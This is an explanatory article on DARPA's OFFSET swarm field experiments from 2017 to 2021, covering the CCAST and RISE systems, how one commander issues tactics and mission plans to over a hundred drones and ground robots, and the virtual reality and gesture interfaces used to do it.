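# DARPA's OFFSET swarm field experiments and the workload of the swarm commander

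## The OFFSET program and its field experiments

OFFSET, short for OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics, was a program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). From 2017 to 2021, DARPA paid two teams of contractors to build swarms of small flying and driving robots and test them in mock towns at military training sites. By the last trial, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, each team could operate more than a hundred vehicles at once, usually with one person in command.

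Roboticists normally use "swarm" to mean identical machines that coordinate in ways borrowed from biology, as Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) note in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, which describes one team's system. The term was broader in OFFSET, where a swarm was a mixed force of aircraft and ground vehicles that a person could direct as a group.

### What DARPA wanted

DARPA's OFFSET program planned for small infantry units to carry out missions in cities with 250 or more small robots, according to its official page. Buildings hide dangers from soldiers on foot, and narrow streets hamper movement and radio communication. The swarm would go in ahead of the soldiers and report back to them.

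The difficulty was how many robots one person could control. Steinquest (2021), in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, quotes the program manager, Timothy Chung, as saying that many military robots still needed one soldier each, and that one soldier might soon manage a handful. Chung did not want "100-250 Soldiers or Marines running around with joysticks in their hands". He wanted a single operator working alongside a swarm commander, so his version of the goal required two people.

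DARPA planned to get there in three steps, which Chung (2021), in *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)*, a briefing for a Navy audience, calls vignettes:

- isolate an urban objective over about two city blocks in 15 to 30 minutes, with a swarm of 50;
- conduct a raid over about four blocks in one to two hours, with a swarm of 100;
- seize key terrain over about eight blocks in four to six hours, with a swarm of 250.

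The length of a mission and the number of robots both matter to the commander. Someone who can keep a swarm busy for half an hour may not be able to do it for six hours. Larger swarms were a goal from the start. Bull (2017), in *OSU Helping Develop Swarm Drone Capability For Urban Combat Scenarios*, reported a three-and-a-half-year, $7 million contract and quoted Julie Adams, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, on the planned increase from about 50 robots over two blocks to 250 over eight.

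### Chung's earlier swarm of fifty aircraft

Chung had already tried something similar at the Naval Postgraduate School. According to the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015), his laboratory flew fifty unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) together over Camp Roberts, California, on 27 August 2015. Two people controlled the aircraft, which flew in two groups of 25, followed leaders and exchanged information by radio.

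Chung, Clement and colleagues (2016) describe controlling a swarm with two people in *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs*. With conventional control stations, their operators had tired and lost track beyond five or six aircraft because they had to attend to each one separately. The traditional remedy is to add operators and give each of them perhaps five to ten aircraft, but then the crew grows with the swarm. Chung's group instead divided the work by function between a "swarm operator", who commanded the aircraft, and a "swarm monitor", who watched their health. Many commands went out as a single broadcast to all or most of the aircraft, which then divided the tasks among themselves.

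However, the two controllers were a small part of the crew. If technicians had spent twenty minutes checking each aircraft at a single station, preparing fifty would have taken more than sixteen hours. Chung and colleagues cut the check to under ten minutes and ran three stations side by side, but still allowed nearly four hours for all fifty aircraft. Taranta and colleagues regard this work as a direct predecessor of OFFSET, which added ground vehicles, a town full of obstacles and a simulated enemy.

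### Two teams and many contributors

DARPA called its two main contractors "swarm systems integrators". Each had to deliver robots, the software to coordinate them, a simulator, an interface for the swarm commander and a library of tactics, meaning orders that a group of vehicles carries out together. Raytheon BBN led one team, with Oregon State University and the company SIFT, and named its system CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics). Northrop Grumman led the other and named its system RISE (Rapid Integration Swarm Ecosystem).

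The teams used the title "swarm commander" for different jobs. CCAST's swarm commander gave the swarm its orders through a virtual reality headset. Northrop Grumman called the person in that role the swarm operator and used "swarm commander" for the superior who decided on the plan but did not direct the robots.

Outside groups, which DARPA called "sprinters", supplied single pieces of technology under short contracts. Chung's briefing lists 35 such efforts over five rounds. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarm Systems Integrators Demonstrate Tactics to Conduct Urban Raid* (2020) describes several from the third experiment. Charles River Analytics, Case Western and Northwestern University brought ways to direct a swarm by gesture or touch, while Carnegie Mellon University and Soar Technology brought tactics, such as one for searching and mapping a building. Sentien Robotics later brought a trailer that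 stored, charged and launched up to 80 drones.

### The field experiments

The program tested all this in field experiments, or FXs, which DARPA planned to hold about every six months. Engineers from the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific wrote the scenarios and wired the towns. In the table, the planned sizes come from Chung's schedule, and the CCAST figures come from *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023). UGV stands for unmanned ground vehicle.

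| Experiment | Date | Site | Task | Planned swarm | Hardware vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FX-0 | March 2018 | New York Fire Department training ground, Randall's Island | Indoor test of Northrop Grumman's robot software | – | – |
| FX-1 | 22–25 October 2018 | Camp Roberts, California | Isolate an urban objective | 50 | – |
| FX-2 | 5–13 June 2019 | Fort Benning, Georgia | Isolate and secure a mock city hall | 50 | RISE: "dozens" |
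| FX-3 | 7–19 December 2019 | Camp Shelby, Mississippi | Raid to find items hidden in buildings | 100 | CCAST: up to 55 UAVs and 30 UGVs |
| FX-4 | 1–12 August 2020 | Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | Locate and secure several items in stages | 100 | CCAST: up to 50 UAVs and 60 UGVs |
| FX-5 | January 2021 (planned) | Camp Shelby, Mississippi (planned) | Cancelled | 250 | None |
| FX-6 | 3–19 November 2021 | Fort Campbell, Tennessee | Find and secure high-value targets in a defended town | 250 | CCAST: up to 139 UAVs and 44 UGVs; RISE: 84 air and 90 ground vehicles at once |

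The "dozens" in the FX-2 entry is Northrop Grumman's word, from a release that ASDNews (2019) reprinted. Taranta and colleagues date FX-4 to June 2020, but Chung's schedule lists August. A photograph from the site is dated 10 August, which supports Chung's date (the military media service DVIDS, *NIWC Pacific's swarming experimentation aims to advance autonomous warfare*, 2021).

The tasks grew quickly. DARPA's *Teams Test Swarm Autonomy in Second Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2019) compares the job at FX-2 to that of firefighters who set up a boundary around a burning building. The robots had to find the mock city hall, surround it, secure an object inside and then secure the building, while keeping watch on the surrounding streets. Runs lasted up to 30 minutes. DARPA's *Teams Demonstrate Swarm Tactics in Fourth Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2020) reports that the teams at FX-4 received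 performance data after each run and reworked their strategies for the next one. By FX-6, a run could last three and a half hours.

FX-5 never took place, which Taranta and colleagues attribute to COVID-19. As a result, the hardest of the three steps had one experiment instead of the planned two. DARPA also moved FX-6 from Lewis-McChord in the summer of 2021 to Fort Campbell in November, so fifteen months separated the last two trials. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) refers to six field experiments, which is correct only if the total includes the early session on Randall's Island.

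Because of the gap, the CCAST team had a lot to try for the first time at FX-6. Two of its UAV models, which made up 78 of its 139 aircraft, had never been used in a field experiment.

Neither team reached the final target of 250 hardware vehicles in one swarm. Brown and Adams (2023) write in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* that CCAST had intended to bring at least 250 vehicles, but that circumstances beyond its control limited the entire fleet to 183. That fleet consisted of the 139 UAVs and 44 UGVs in the table, and each shift used only some of them. Northrop Grumman brought 274 vehicles and had 174 in use at once by the end of the event. No run lasted the four to six hours originally planned. The town was about 305 meters across and had some forty-five buildings.

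### Rules of the exercise

The organizers fixed AprilTags to walls, roofs and boxes around the town, both inside and outside buildings. AprilTags are printed square codes that resemble QR codes and that a robot's camera can read easily. Each tag represented an artifact, the program's word for anything that mattered to the mission: a hostile, a civilian, an improvised bomb, a piece of intelligence, a way into a building or a high-value target. When a robot read a tag, it looked up the tag's number in a table to identify the artifact.

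At FX-6 the tags had two layers. A robot could read the outer code from farther away, but it identified only a general category, such as a person. To determine whether the person was hostile, friendly or harmless, the robot had to get close enough to read the small code inside. A few tags were electronic displays that the organizers could change as the scenario developed.

With the tags, the robots did not have to recognize a hostile by sight, which is one of the hardest parts of real reconnaissance. They still had to search a large area, get close and react in time.

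The organizers paired some artifacts with small computers that communicated by Bluetooth, so that these artifacts could act on nearby robots. A robot that came within range of a bomb or a hostile could lose the encounter and be counted as neutralized. It then stopped its task and could not contribute to the mission until a medic, another kind of artifact, revived it, although the commander could still move it around the town.

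Every CCAST vehicle carried its own simulated weapon, either an electronic payload, which could disable a bomb, or an anti-personnel payload, which could secure an adversary. Some artifacts required several robots with the right mix of payloads to act at the same time.

When a CCAST ground vehicle was neutralized, it drove itself to a medic if the swarm had already found one, and otherwise returned to the launch area. Neutralized aircraft flew back and landed. At FX-6, the scenario neutralized so many vehicles so early that the organizers introduced a mobile medic, a person who walked among the landed aircraft and revived them with a Bluetooth device. For safety, the medic had to wait until a large number had landed. A commander's available force could therefore shrink within minutes and return in batches.

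These preparations grew along with the swarms. Chung's briefing lists 811 different tags and 83 of the small computers at FX-4. Taranta and colleagues list 1,901 tags and 136 computers at FX-6, joined by more than eight kilometers of network cable.

In the FX-6 scenario, an enemy force held the town and was developing a weaponized contagion somewhere in its buildings. Friendly forces had a foothold at the southern end. CCAST's missions usually had three phases: gathering intelligence across the town, using it to locate the high-value target, and securing the target. The UAVs were busiest in the first phase, since CCAST often began a shift by sending them to examine many buildings at once.

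The organizers' guide divided the mission slightly differently, with a reconnaissance phase followed by the isolation of objectives, a raid and the seizure of terrain. Northrop Grumman's figure of 174 vehicles under one operator is for a swarm that took part mainly in the reconnaissance. The later phases required robots inside buildings, and its ground vehicles could not determine their position or sense their surroundings precisely enough to drive through doorways unaided.

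### Cheap vehicles, real and virtual

Both teams built their swarms from small commercial machines, because a fleet of hundreds is affordable only if each vehicle is cheap. Brown and Adams list what CCAST had at FX-6:

| Model | Type | Approximate price | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aion Robotics R1 | Wheeled UGV | $3,600 | 44 |
| 3DR Solo | Multi-rotor UAV | $750 | 40 |
| Uvify IFO-S | Multi-rotor UAV | $3,900 | 21 |
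| ModalAI VOXL M500 | Multi-rotor UAV | $2,300 | 69 |
| ModalAI Seeker | Multi-rotor UAV | $2,700 | 9 |

At those prices, the 183 vehicles cost about $450,000 in total. The largest is roughly half a meter long. Their low cost limited what they could do. Most of the UAVs could not operate indoors, and a battery gave an aircraft ten to twenty minutes of flight, though the ground vehicles could last through the longest shift. Aircraft with forward-facing cameras could inspect walls, and those with downward-facing cameras were useful for roofs and open ground.

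Northrop Grumman used two of the same models, with 158 IFO-S quadcopters and 97 R1 rovers at FX-6. It added 19 fixed-wing aircraft that took off vertically and surveyed the town. They stayed up longer than the quadcopters but needed wide open space to turn.

Many of the robots in the experiments were simulated. Both systems could run virtual vehicles alongside real ones, and the commander gave orders to both kinds in the same way. CCAST's interface marked virtual vehicles with a dashed gray box on their symbols. The simulator also modeled battery drain. A simulated Solo typically lasted 22 minutes and a simulated M500 lasted 30, somewhat longer than the real aircraft.

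Simulation let the teams rehearse missions, enlarge a swarm beyond the hardware they owned, and try equipment that nobody had built. At FX-4, real aircraft flew around real buildings at Lewis-McChord while software from the Michigan Tech Research Institute produced the floor plans that a through-wall sensor might have returned. When rain stopped work at Fort Campbell on 11 November 2021, the CCAST team ran five shifts in a hotel conference room using only virtual vehicles.

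A virtual vehicle only partly reproduces the workload that a real one places on the swarm commander. It appears on the display and needs orders like a real vehicle, but nobody has to change its battery, and it cannot injure anyone by falling. A count of the vehicles under one person's command therefore means little unless it separates virtual vehicles from real ones.

### One person and a hundred robots

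Earlier research gave reason to doubt that one person could manage so many. Taranta and colleagues cite experiments in which an operator handled between eight and twelve robots at a time, and they describe a standard estimate called fan-out, the number of similar robots that one person can keep working:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long it takes to give the robot the attention it needs. If a robot takes one minute to instruct and then works alone for nine, one person can run ten of them. For one person to run a hundred with the same instruction time, each robot would have to work alone for 99 minutes, but a CCAST aircraft had to land after twenty minutes at most.

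The commander therefore could not control the robots one by one. Both teams had the commander give one order to a whole group and left the details to software, so a single interaction covered many vehicles. In the field, the commander could still have to attend to a single vehicle when it lost contact, failed at its task or ran into hostiles, so group orders removed the limit only in principle.

OFFSET left open whether a person can absorb all that without being overloaded. Adams and colleagues posed this question in the title of their paper and answered yes, after fitting CCAST's two commanders with sensors at FX-6. Both commanders had worked on the system since the program began in 2017. DARPA planned to put a newly trained soldier in charge of a swarm only later, at an Army experiment at Fort Benning in February 2022.

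## Ordering a swarm by tactics and mission plans

Both OFFSET teams passed group orders down through layers of software, which worked out how each robot should move and could also choose the robots. Chung compares the layers to a team sport:

| Layer | Chung's comparison | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Game | The overall objective | Find and secure a high-value target |
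| Tactic | Play | A group of robots | Survey a building |
| Primitive | Behavior | One robot | Move to a point and avoid threats on the way |
| Algorithm | Skill | One robot's sensors and motors | Plan a path, read a tag or set a speed |

The commander normally works with tactics and leaves the primitives to the software. Taranta and colleagues explain that an overhead scan, for instance, divides an area into regions and issues a separate "move-to" primitive for each one. Tactics can also contain other tactics. A tactic for breaching a building could combine watching it, entering it, exploring the rooms and securing what is inside.

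A robot can run several primitives at once. One moves the robot to its destination while another keeps collecting information from its sensors and from other robots. A third can interrupt the journey to engage a threat that the robot cannot escape.

### From an order to a motor

CCAST's most common tactic in the first phase of a mission was the building survey, which the team called Surveil. It needs five UAVs: four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Brown and Adams describe how the order is carried out:

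1. The commander selects a building in the virtual reality interface and requests a survey.
2. The interface sends the tactic to the dispatcher, the software that turns tactics into vehicle instructions. If the commander has not named any aircraft, the dispatcher picks the nearest unassigned ones with the right cameras.
3. Each UAV takes off and climbs to a randomly assigned height, which was between 25 and 50 meters at FX-6. Meanwhile, its onboard computer looks for a route.
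4. The UAV flies to the building above the roofs and treetops. Aircraft that inspect the walls then descend, often to about five meters, so that their cameras can read the tags.
5. When the survey is finished, each UAV returns to the spot from which it took off, unless it has another tactic to carry out.

The onboard computer finds a route by trying many possible paths, partly at random, and it keeps improving the best one as the aircraft moves. The randomness helps spread the swarm out, because two aircraft with the same destination will usually find different paths. An aircraft that finds no clear path hovers and tries again.

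To follow the route, RISE's quadcopters use obstacle-avoidance software to set their speed and direction, and a separate flight controller adjusts the motors to match. CCAST's newer aircraft also used a flight controller to adjust the motors. The commander therefore does not have to specify a route, speed or motor thrust, and can start a five-aircraft building survey with one request.

### How grouping reduces the commander's effort

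Taranta and colleagues use the term "command complexity" for how an operator's total effort grows with the number of robots, an idea they take from Lewis, Wang and Scerri. If *n* robots work independently and each needs its own order, effort grows in proportion to *n*, written O(*n*). If one order covers several robots, effort can grow more slowly. The ideal is O(1), where effort stays the same whatever the swarm's size.

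To illustrate the size of the saving with invented figures, suppose a commander wants forty UAVs to survey eight buildings, with five UAVs at each. Specifying a task, including the building, takes 10 seconds, and picking out each aircraft takes another 5 seconds. In the table, *n* is the number of aircraft, *g* is the number in each group, *t* is the time to specify a task and *c* is the time to pick an aircraft.

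| Method | Total time | Result for forty UAVs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate order for each UAV | *n*(*t* + *c*) | 40 × 15 s = 10 minutes |
| One tactic per building, with software choosing the UAVs | (*n*/*g*)*t* | 8 × 10 s = 1 minute 20 seconds |
| One tactic per building, with the commander choosing every UAV | (*n*/*g*)*t* + *nc* | 80 s + 200 s = 4 minutes 40 seconds |

Giving forty UAVs separate orders would take ten minutes. Each can fly for only ten to twenty minutes, so the first might be coming back for new batteries as the last took off. By using eight tactics instead, the commander could have all forty on their way in less than a minute and a half.

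Choosing the aircraft by hand loses much of this advantage. The commander still issues only eight tactics but has to make forty selections, so the effort again grows with every aircraft added.

Even when the software chooses, groups of a fixed size only divide the commander's work by a constant. Eighty UAVs surveying sixteen buildings would need sixteen tactics, twice as many as before. The number of orders will grow with the swarm unless each order covers a larger group or a larger part of the mission.

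Close coordination between robots can add further to the operator's workload. Taranta and colleagues repeat an example from Lewis in which two robots push on the corners of a box. The operator must switch between them to keep the box straight, so the second robot more than doubles the work. If an operator had to coordinate the timing of every pair of robots, five robots would involve 10 pairs and ten robots would involve 45.

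OFFSET included tasks of this kind, since some artifacts required several robots with the right payloads to act at once. One order is enough for such a task only if the software can coordinate the robots' timing.

Group orders also depend on robots that can finish the job without help. Taranta and colleagues report that hardware errors and insufficient automation sometimes kept RISE's operator from creating new work for the swarm, leaving robots idle. They expect better hardware and new tactics to solve the problem, and propose a user study in simulation once those tactics are ready. Their field results cannot confirm that expectation, because they tested their existing robots and tactics at FX-6.

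### Preparing a CCAST mission plan

A mission plan let CCAST's commander release many tactics with a single action. Someone still had to write them, but before the shift instead of during it.

The team wrote its plans in a separate program, the mission planner, using a library of ready-made tactics. Chung lists about forty tactics for CCAST, including surveying an area, cordoning off a building, patrolling and reviving vehicles at a medic. When choosing among them, the team considered how many vehicles were available, what equipment they carried, how much room the launch area had and what it had learned from earlier missions. A tactic in the plan could require a particular camera or payload, or wait for another tactic to finish.

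The team then ran the plan in CCAST's simulator and revised it. The simulator contained no hostiles or bombs. After FX-6, Brown and Adams used it to rerun the plan from the shift of 16 November 2021. Heavy defenses at one building in the town had soon put the real aircraft there out of play, but the simulated ones survived and got in each other's way. Rehearsal could therefore help the team plan the traffic, but not predict how many aircraft would be left for the next phase.

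Up to this point, the plan did not have to specify particular vehicles. Once the crew had placed the vehicles in the launch area and switched them on, the software matched the roles in the plan to vehicles on the network. As with single tactics, it assigned each task to the nearest suitable vehicles.

The plan saved after this step contained the aircraft's tail numbers. Brown and Adams had to delete them before reusing the plan in simulation, because the dispatcher would otherwise have tried to send aircraft that did not exist there.

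### Releasing the plan and adding to it

Adams and colleagues describe a mission plan as a tree of nodes, each of which contains one or more tactics. A tactic can start:

- at the beginning of the mission;
- when the commander or the software triggers a signal;
- when an earlier tactic meets a set condition for completion.

Signals let the commander hold back a phase until conditions were right. They could also divide a phase into smaller parts. Most of CCAST's plans began with building surveys grouped by region, and each region had its own signal. Keeping the groups in separate regions reduced the risk of collisions as aircraft left or returned to the launch area.

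The 16 November shift shows how much the commander had to add to a plan. The team had 81 UAVs and 10 UGVs ready in the launch area. In the first minute, the commander released eight survey tactics, each covering several buildings. This saved much more work than in the invented example, where each tactic covered only one building.

The commander then had to deal with individual aircraft. Mostly between the fifth and fifteenth minutes, they moved blocked UAVs to a slightly different height, stopped some tactics, and gave new tasks to the aircraft this freed and to others still in the launch area.

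By the fifteenth minute, most of the UAVs had come back because they had finished, run low on power or been neutralized by an artifact. The mobile medic revived the neutralized ones, and the crew changed the batteries. The commander spent the next 15 minutes sending out as many aircraft as possible. The plan for the second phase did not begin until 54 minutes into the shift, and even then the commander kept creating new tactics.

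The prepared plan was therefore most useful for getting a large force moving quickly. Once the swarm had suffered losses and new information had come in, the commander had to compose many of the orders on the spot.

### Choosing vehicles by name, by label or automatically

For each new tactic, CCAST's commander could specify the vehicles in three ways:

| Method | Who carries out the tactic | Cost in time | Commander's control |
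|---|---|---|---|
| Call sign | The vehicles that the commander names | Highest, because the commander has to pick each vehicle | Exact choice of vehicles |
| Swarm label | Vehicles that carry the group's label | One choice for the whole group, once the labels exist | Choice of group |
| Wildcard | Vehicles that the dispatcher selects | Lowest | Choice of task and target only |

Adams and colleagues report that explicitly selecting both the tactic and the vehicles gives the commander great control but takes time. They give no timings for the three methods, so the rest of this comparison is based on how much the commander has to specify for each.

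The interface offered some intermediate options. If the commander started from a vehicle or a building, the software could fill in part of the order, and the commander could correct it before sending. The commander could also give very simple orders without further details, such as pointing at one aircraft to send it home or pointing at a building to have the dispatcher organize the survey.

A wildcard works well when any suitable vehicle will do. The dispatcher takes into account each vehicle's availability, equipment and distance from the target, but it has no information about the commander's wish to save a particular group for later. To hold that group in reserve, the commander would have to direct the order to other vehicles by name or label.

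Automatic selection could also keep a tactic going after the first UAV ran low on power, without the commander repeating the order. Brown and Adams describe two forms of this. If the task needed constant coverage, the UAV asked for a replacement and stayed until it arrived. If the task could tolerate a gap, the UAV handed the task back to the dispatcher and left at once, and the dispatcher sent another UAV to continue.

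### How robots bid for tasks in RISE

RISE also assigned work through central software, but its robots helped determine which of them was best suited to each job. When the swarm operator issued a tactic, a program named PyC2 divided it into jobs and announced them over the network. Each robot replied with a bid, a number based on factors such as its distance from the job, its remaining battery power and the condition of its hardware. PyC2 compared the bids and assigned the jobs.

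This method accounted for more than distance. For example, a nearby robot with a weak battery could lose a job to a fully charged one farther away. The operator did not take part in the bidding but could limit a tactic to a group of robots by drawing a loop around them on the screen.

According to Taranta and colleagues, the final decision was kept in one place because this made it clear which robots would receive a task and when, and reduced the number of messages on a crowded network. But the swarm could not receive new tasks if PyC2 failed, and neither could a single robot that lost contact with the program.

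Heron Systems, one of DARPA's outside contributors, showed an alternative at Fort Benning in which the robots ran the auctions among themselves. A robot without direct contact with the operator's station could still take on a task if it could communicate with other robots. Northrop Grumman nevertheless kept its central system, though the team later planned to run PyC2 on the robots to remove the single point of failure.

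### Writing new tactics

Northrop Grumman's engineers also used PyC2 to write tactics. They wrote in Python, a widely used programming language, and did not need to know how to program a robot. For each tactic, they specified its name, the gesture that called it up, the information it needed from the operator and the steps it performed. PyC2 sent this description to the operator's interface, where the new tactic became available without changes to the menus.

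Taranta and colleagues print the entire program for a tactic named Hold Position, which surrounds an object with robots. It takes about sixty lines. The operator draws a closed line around the object, and the program then:

1. places evenly spaced points along the line, one for each robot, with eight as the default;
2. calculates the direction that a robot at each point must face in order to look inward;
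3. creates a "move-to" job for each point, including the height and how long to stay there;
4. submits the jobs for bidding.

The operator gives one order whether the line needs eight robots or twenty. The "move-to" primitive on each robot handles steering and obstacle avoidance, so the program contains no instructions for them.

Before PyC2, engineers had to write part of a tactic in the interface and part in the robots' own software. PyC2 reduced development time from weeks to hours, according to Taranta and colleagues.

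In FX-6, the team wanted aircraft with low batteries to land near a collection point instead of at the nearest clear spot. Engineers changed the landing tactic and tested it in simulation within two hours, then used it the same day with more than seventy aircraft. This was fast for software development but far too slow for an operator who needed a new maneuver during a fight.

### Playbooks and chains of tactics

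The RISE team drew on the "playbook" approach to automation, which Miller, Pelican and Goldman described in 2000. In team sports, a coach can call a play by name because the players have already learned what each of them must do. With a playbook for robots, the operator chooses a play from a library and adjusts it, and the automation adapts it to the situation.

Taranta and colleagues also mention an earlier robot interface modeled on the strategy games *WarCraft* and *StarCraft*, in which a player can direct a whole army with commands such as "attack" or "build".

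Plays are more useful if the operator can combine them. In RISE, the operator could chain tactics so that one began when another succeeded. If a tactic failed, the tactics that depended on it also failed.

The operator could change this rule with connecting symbols for "and", "or" and "not". An "and" required every earlier tactic to succeed, while an "or" required only one. With a "not", the next tactic started if the previous one failed, so the operator could prepare a fallback.

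One of the team's opening plans at FX-6 used a chain of timers to stagger the launch:

| Time | Order |
|---|---|
| Start | Three fixed-wing aircraft scan the town from above |
| After one minute | Quadcopters carry out overhead scans of three areas |
| After two minutes | Ground vehicles drive north to two deployment zones |

The operator needed only nine tactics to deploy every available robot. Three were the timers, so only six moved robots. The operator also had to prepare fourteen drawn elements, such as search areas and routes, which the count of tactics leaves out. Some marked off the areas around trees that were missing from the digital map, because the path planner would otherwise have sent robots there.

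During FX-6, Northrop Grumman used only thirteen different tactics, two of which relied on virtual sensors. Taranta and colleagues say this was enough because their robots could not do much more without help. With better navigation, the team would have needed more tactics to coordinate assaults and secure buildings. The operator's work might therefore not have stayed as simple if the robots had been able to take part in the later phases.

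### What is hard to change during a mission

CCAST designed its mission planner for use before the shift. During the mission, the commander could decide when to trigger a signal, stop tactics already running and issue new ones. These options let the commander work around a plan without rewriting it.

Suppose the second phase of a plan is a search of the church, but the first phase reveals that the target is probably in the embassy. The commander could choose not to send the signal for the second phase and order a new search of the embassy instead. But the new tactics would not automatically follow the original plan's sequence. If the team had prepared four consecutive steps, the commander might have to remember them and start each one by hand.

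RISE made it easier to change a plan during a mission because the operator used the same drawing tools as before the mission. The operator could add a tactic to the map at any time, or cancel one by scribbling over its symbol, which also canceled the smaller tasks it had created. The operator still had to notice when the plan no longer suited the situation and decide what should replace it.

Poor radio contact limited both systems. CCAST's vehicles communicated through a central base station and sometimes lost contact when buildings or trees blocked the signal. RISE's robots could relay messages for one another, which helped them communicate around buildings, but they still depended on PyC2 for new tasks. A commander could not give a new task to a robot that was out of contact. RISE also had a separate emergency radio channel that let the operator make all its UAVs land immediately and shut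 off their motors.

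## Commanding through virtual reality and drawn gestures

Before ordering a survey of a building, a commander has to find it and see which vehicles are available. The two OFFSET teams designed very different displays for this. CCAST's commander wore a virtual reality headset and worked inside a three-dimensional model of the town. RISE's operator drew symbols on a view of the town, using a laptop, a touchscreen or a headset.

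### Why CCAST left the flat map

Traditional control stations often show the area from above, with symbols for vehicles and tasks. Adams and colleagues considered this inadequate for OFFSET, largely because much of the work was vertical. A wall is only a line when seen from above, yet four of the five UAVs in a typical building survey were there to inspect walls. The floors of a tall building also overlap in this view, and an aircraft can hide the rover beneath it.

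Groups were also hard to show. A CCAST group could mix aircraft and ground vehicles with different equipment, and its membership changed during the mission. The commander needed to see the whole group but also inspect individual vehicles, sometimes from a vehicle's point of view.

The display mattered more because the commander could not see the real swarm. At FX-6, the command post was on the second floor of a cinder block building, where the commander could hear the UAVs take off and return but not the ground vehicles.

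Buildings in a three-dimensional model can hide the vehicles behind them. Adams and colleagues concluded that the perceived benefits outweighed this drawback, but they were judging their own team's work. Two of the three authors, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker of SIFT, also wrote the main paper on the interface with four SIFT colleagues (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)*, 2023).

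### The town on a sand table

I3 is based on the sand table, a scale model of terrain that officers gather around to plan an operation. The commander wears a Valve Index headset and a chest tracker and holds a controller in each hand. Two beacons on tripods let the system track the commander's movements.

The model combines the shape of the ground, the outlines of named buildings and obstacles, and a detailed surface made from photographs. For FX-6, the team added floor plans so that the commander could look inside buildings, although these showed idealized interiors.

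The commander changes the view by moving the model of the town. While holding down the left controller's trigger, they can drag the model by moving their hand, turn it with a joystick, or resize it by sliding a thumb. Saved viewpoints let them reach important places faster.

The commander uses the right controller to inspect objects and give orders. Pointing at a vehicle brings up its planned route and a symbol that shows its type, equipment, battery level and current task, and whether its position reports are up to date. A threat ring around each hostile or bomb marks the distance at which it can affect a vehicle. When the commander points at one of these hazards, lines connect it to the vehicles assigned to deal with it.

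Vehicles carrying out the same tactic share a color, and the commander can manage the tactic through the group's handle. The mission plan appears above the town as a tree of white disks, and pointing at a disk highlights the vehicles and areas involved. Each signal looks like a red button with a raised cover.

A display stays in front of the commander wherever they look. It shows the number of available UAVs and UGVs, warnings of communication problems, and new sightings and losses. The chest tracker keeps two more panels at the commander's sides. The left panel lists the tactics in progress and lets the commander stop them. The right panel lists hazards and other important artifacts and shows whether the swarm has dealt with them.

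Sounds signal newly detected hazards and neutralized vehicles, and a synthetic voice reports failures with phrases such as "Surveil failed". The controllers also vibrate at important events. These cues can alert a commander who is looking at another part of the town.

The scenarios were too large for I3 to show everything at once. The commander could show or hide whole classes of objects, and the software hid less relevant artifacts unless the commander asked to see them. This reduced clutter, but the commander had to rely on the software to select what was relevant.

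### Three ways to order the same survey

With I3's full menu, a building survey takes several steps:

1. The commander presses a button on the right controller, and a menu opens beside that hand.
2. They open the list of tactics and choose Surveil. The team trimmed this list before each field experiment.
3. They select the building, or draw an area by placing its corners one by one. They can also give the area a height.
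4. They choose the vehicles, adjust any other settings and send the order.

To use the context menu, the commander points at the target building and opens the menu there. If other objects are close to the pointer, the menu's first row lists them too, so the commander can pick the right one. The order form then opens with the building already filled in, and the commander sends it.

The instant command removes the form. The commander points at the building, requests an immediate survey and leaves the rest to the dispatcher.

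Whichever method the commander uses, a marker for the tactic appears in the model, changes as the work progresses and disappears when it is done.

The shortcuts helped only when the commander could accept the software's choice of vehicles. Otherwise, the commander had to inspect vehicles one by one to assemble a group with the right cameras. One of the two commanders called this "not only tedious, but error prone". Placing a point within two feet of an artifact could also be painstaking, because the commander had to allow for errors in the positions of both the artifact and the vehicle, and enlarging the model did not reduce those errors.

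### Drawing commands in RISE

Northrop Grumman designed RISE's interface to need only two-dimensional input, such as from a mouse, stylus or finger. The software projects the motion of hands and headset controllers onto a flat plane. Taranta and colleagues report versions for Windows, Linux, Android, the HoloLens 2 augmented reality headset and the HTC Vive virtual reality headset. An operator who learned the basic commands on one device could therefore use them on another.

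A narrow panel on the left listed the robots or tactics, and a view of the town filled most of the screen. The software included three-dimensional models of the sites at Lewis-McChord, Camp Shelby and Fort Campbell. It could also load an ordinary overhead map for quick tests elsewhere.

There are almost no menus or toolbars. The operator calls up a tactic by drawing its symbol on the town:

| Symbol | Meaning | Settings |
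|---|---|---|
| Circle | Scan an area from above | Height, spacing between points, number of aircraft |
| Arrow pointing right | Follow a route | Height, distance between points |
| Arrow pointing down | Land a UAV at a safe spot nearby | None |
| Lowercase "p" | Mark a point of interest | Position |

To scan an area, the operator outlines it and then draws a circle. An icon appears at the circle's center, and clicking it opens a window with the settings already filled in. By default, the scan uses five aircraft at an automatically chosen height. The operator can issue the order at once or close the window and keep the tactic for later. The icon is black while the tactic is waiting, blue while it is running, green if it has succeeded, and red if it has failed.

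The icon's position determines the target, so the operator does not have to name it. A building scan applies to the building nearest the icon, and an area scan to the nearest marked area. In a narrow street the nearest building could be the wrong one, but the operator can correct this by dragging the icon.

A program called Jackknife recognizes the symbols by comparing each stroke with stored examples. For two-dimensional symbols it was 95% accurate with two examples of each, even when the examples came from other people. RISE's opening plan at FX-6 had nine tactics and fourteen drawn elements. If each of these 23 items needed one symbol, Jackknife would misread about one on average at that accuracy (23 × 5% = 1.15). A mistake should usually do little harm, since the operator still has to issue the tactic after drawing its symbol.

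Adding a gesture takes little work. If engineers name a gesture for a new tactic and the interface has no example of it, the interface prompts the user to draw one. It can recognize the gesture immediately afterward.

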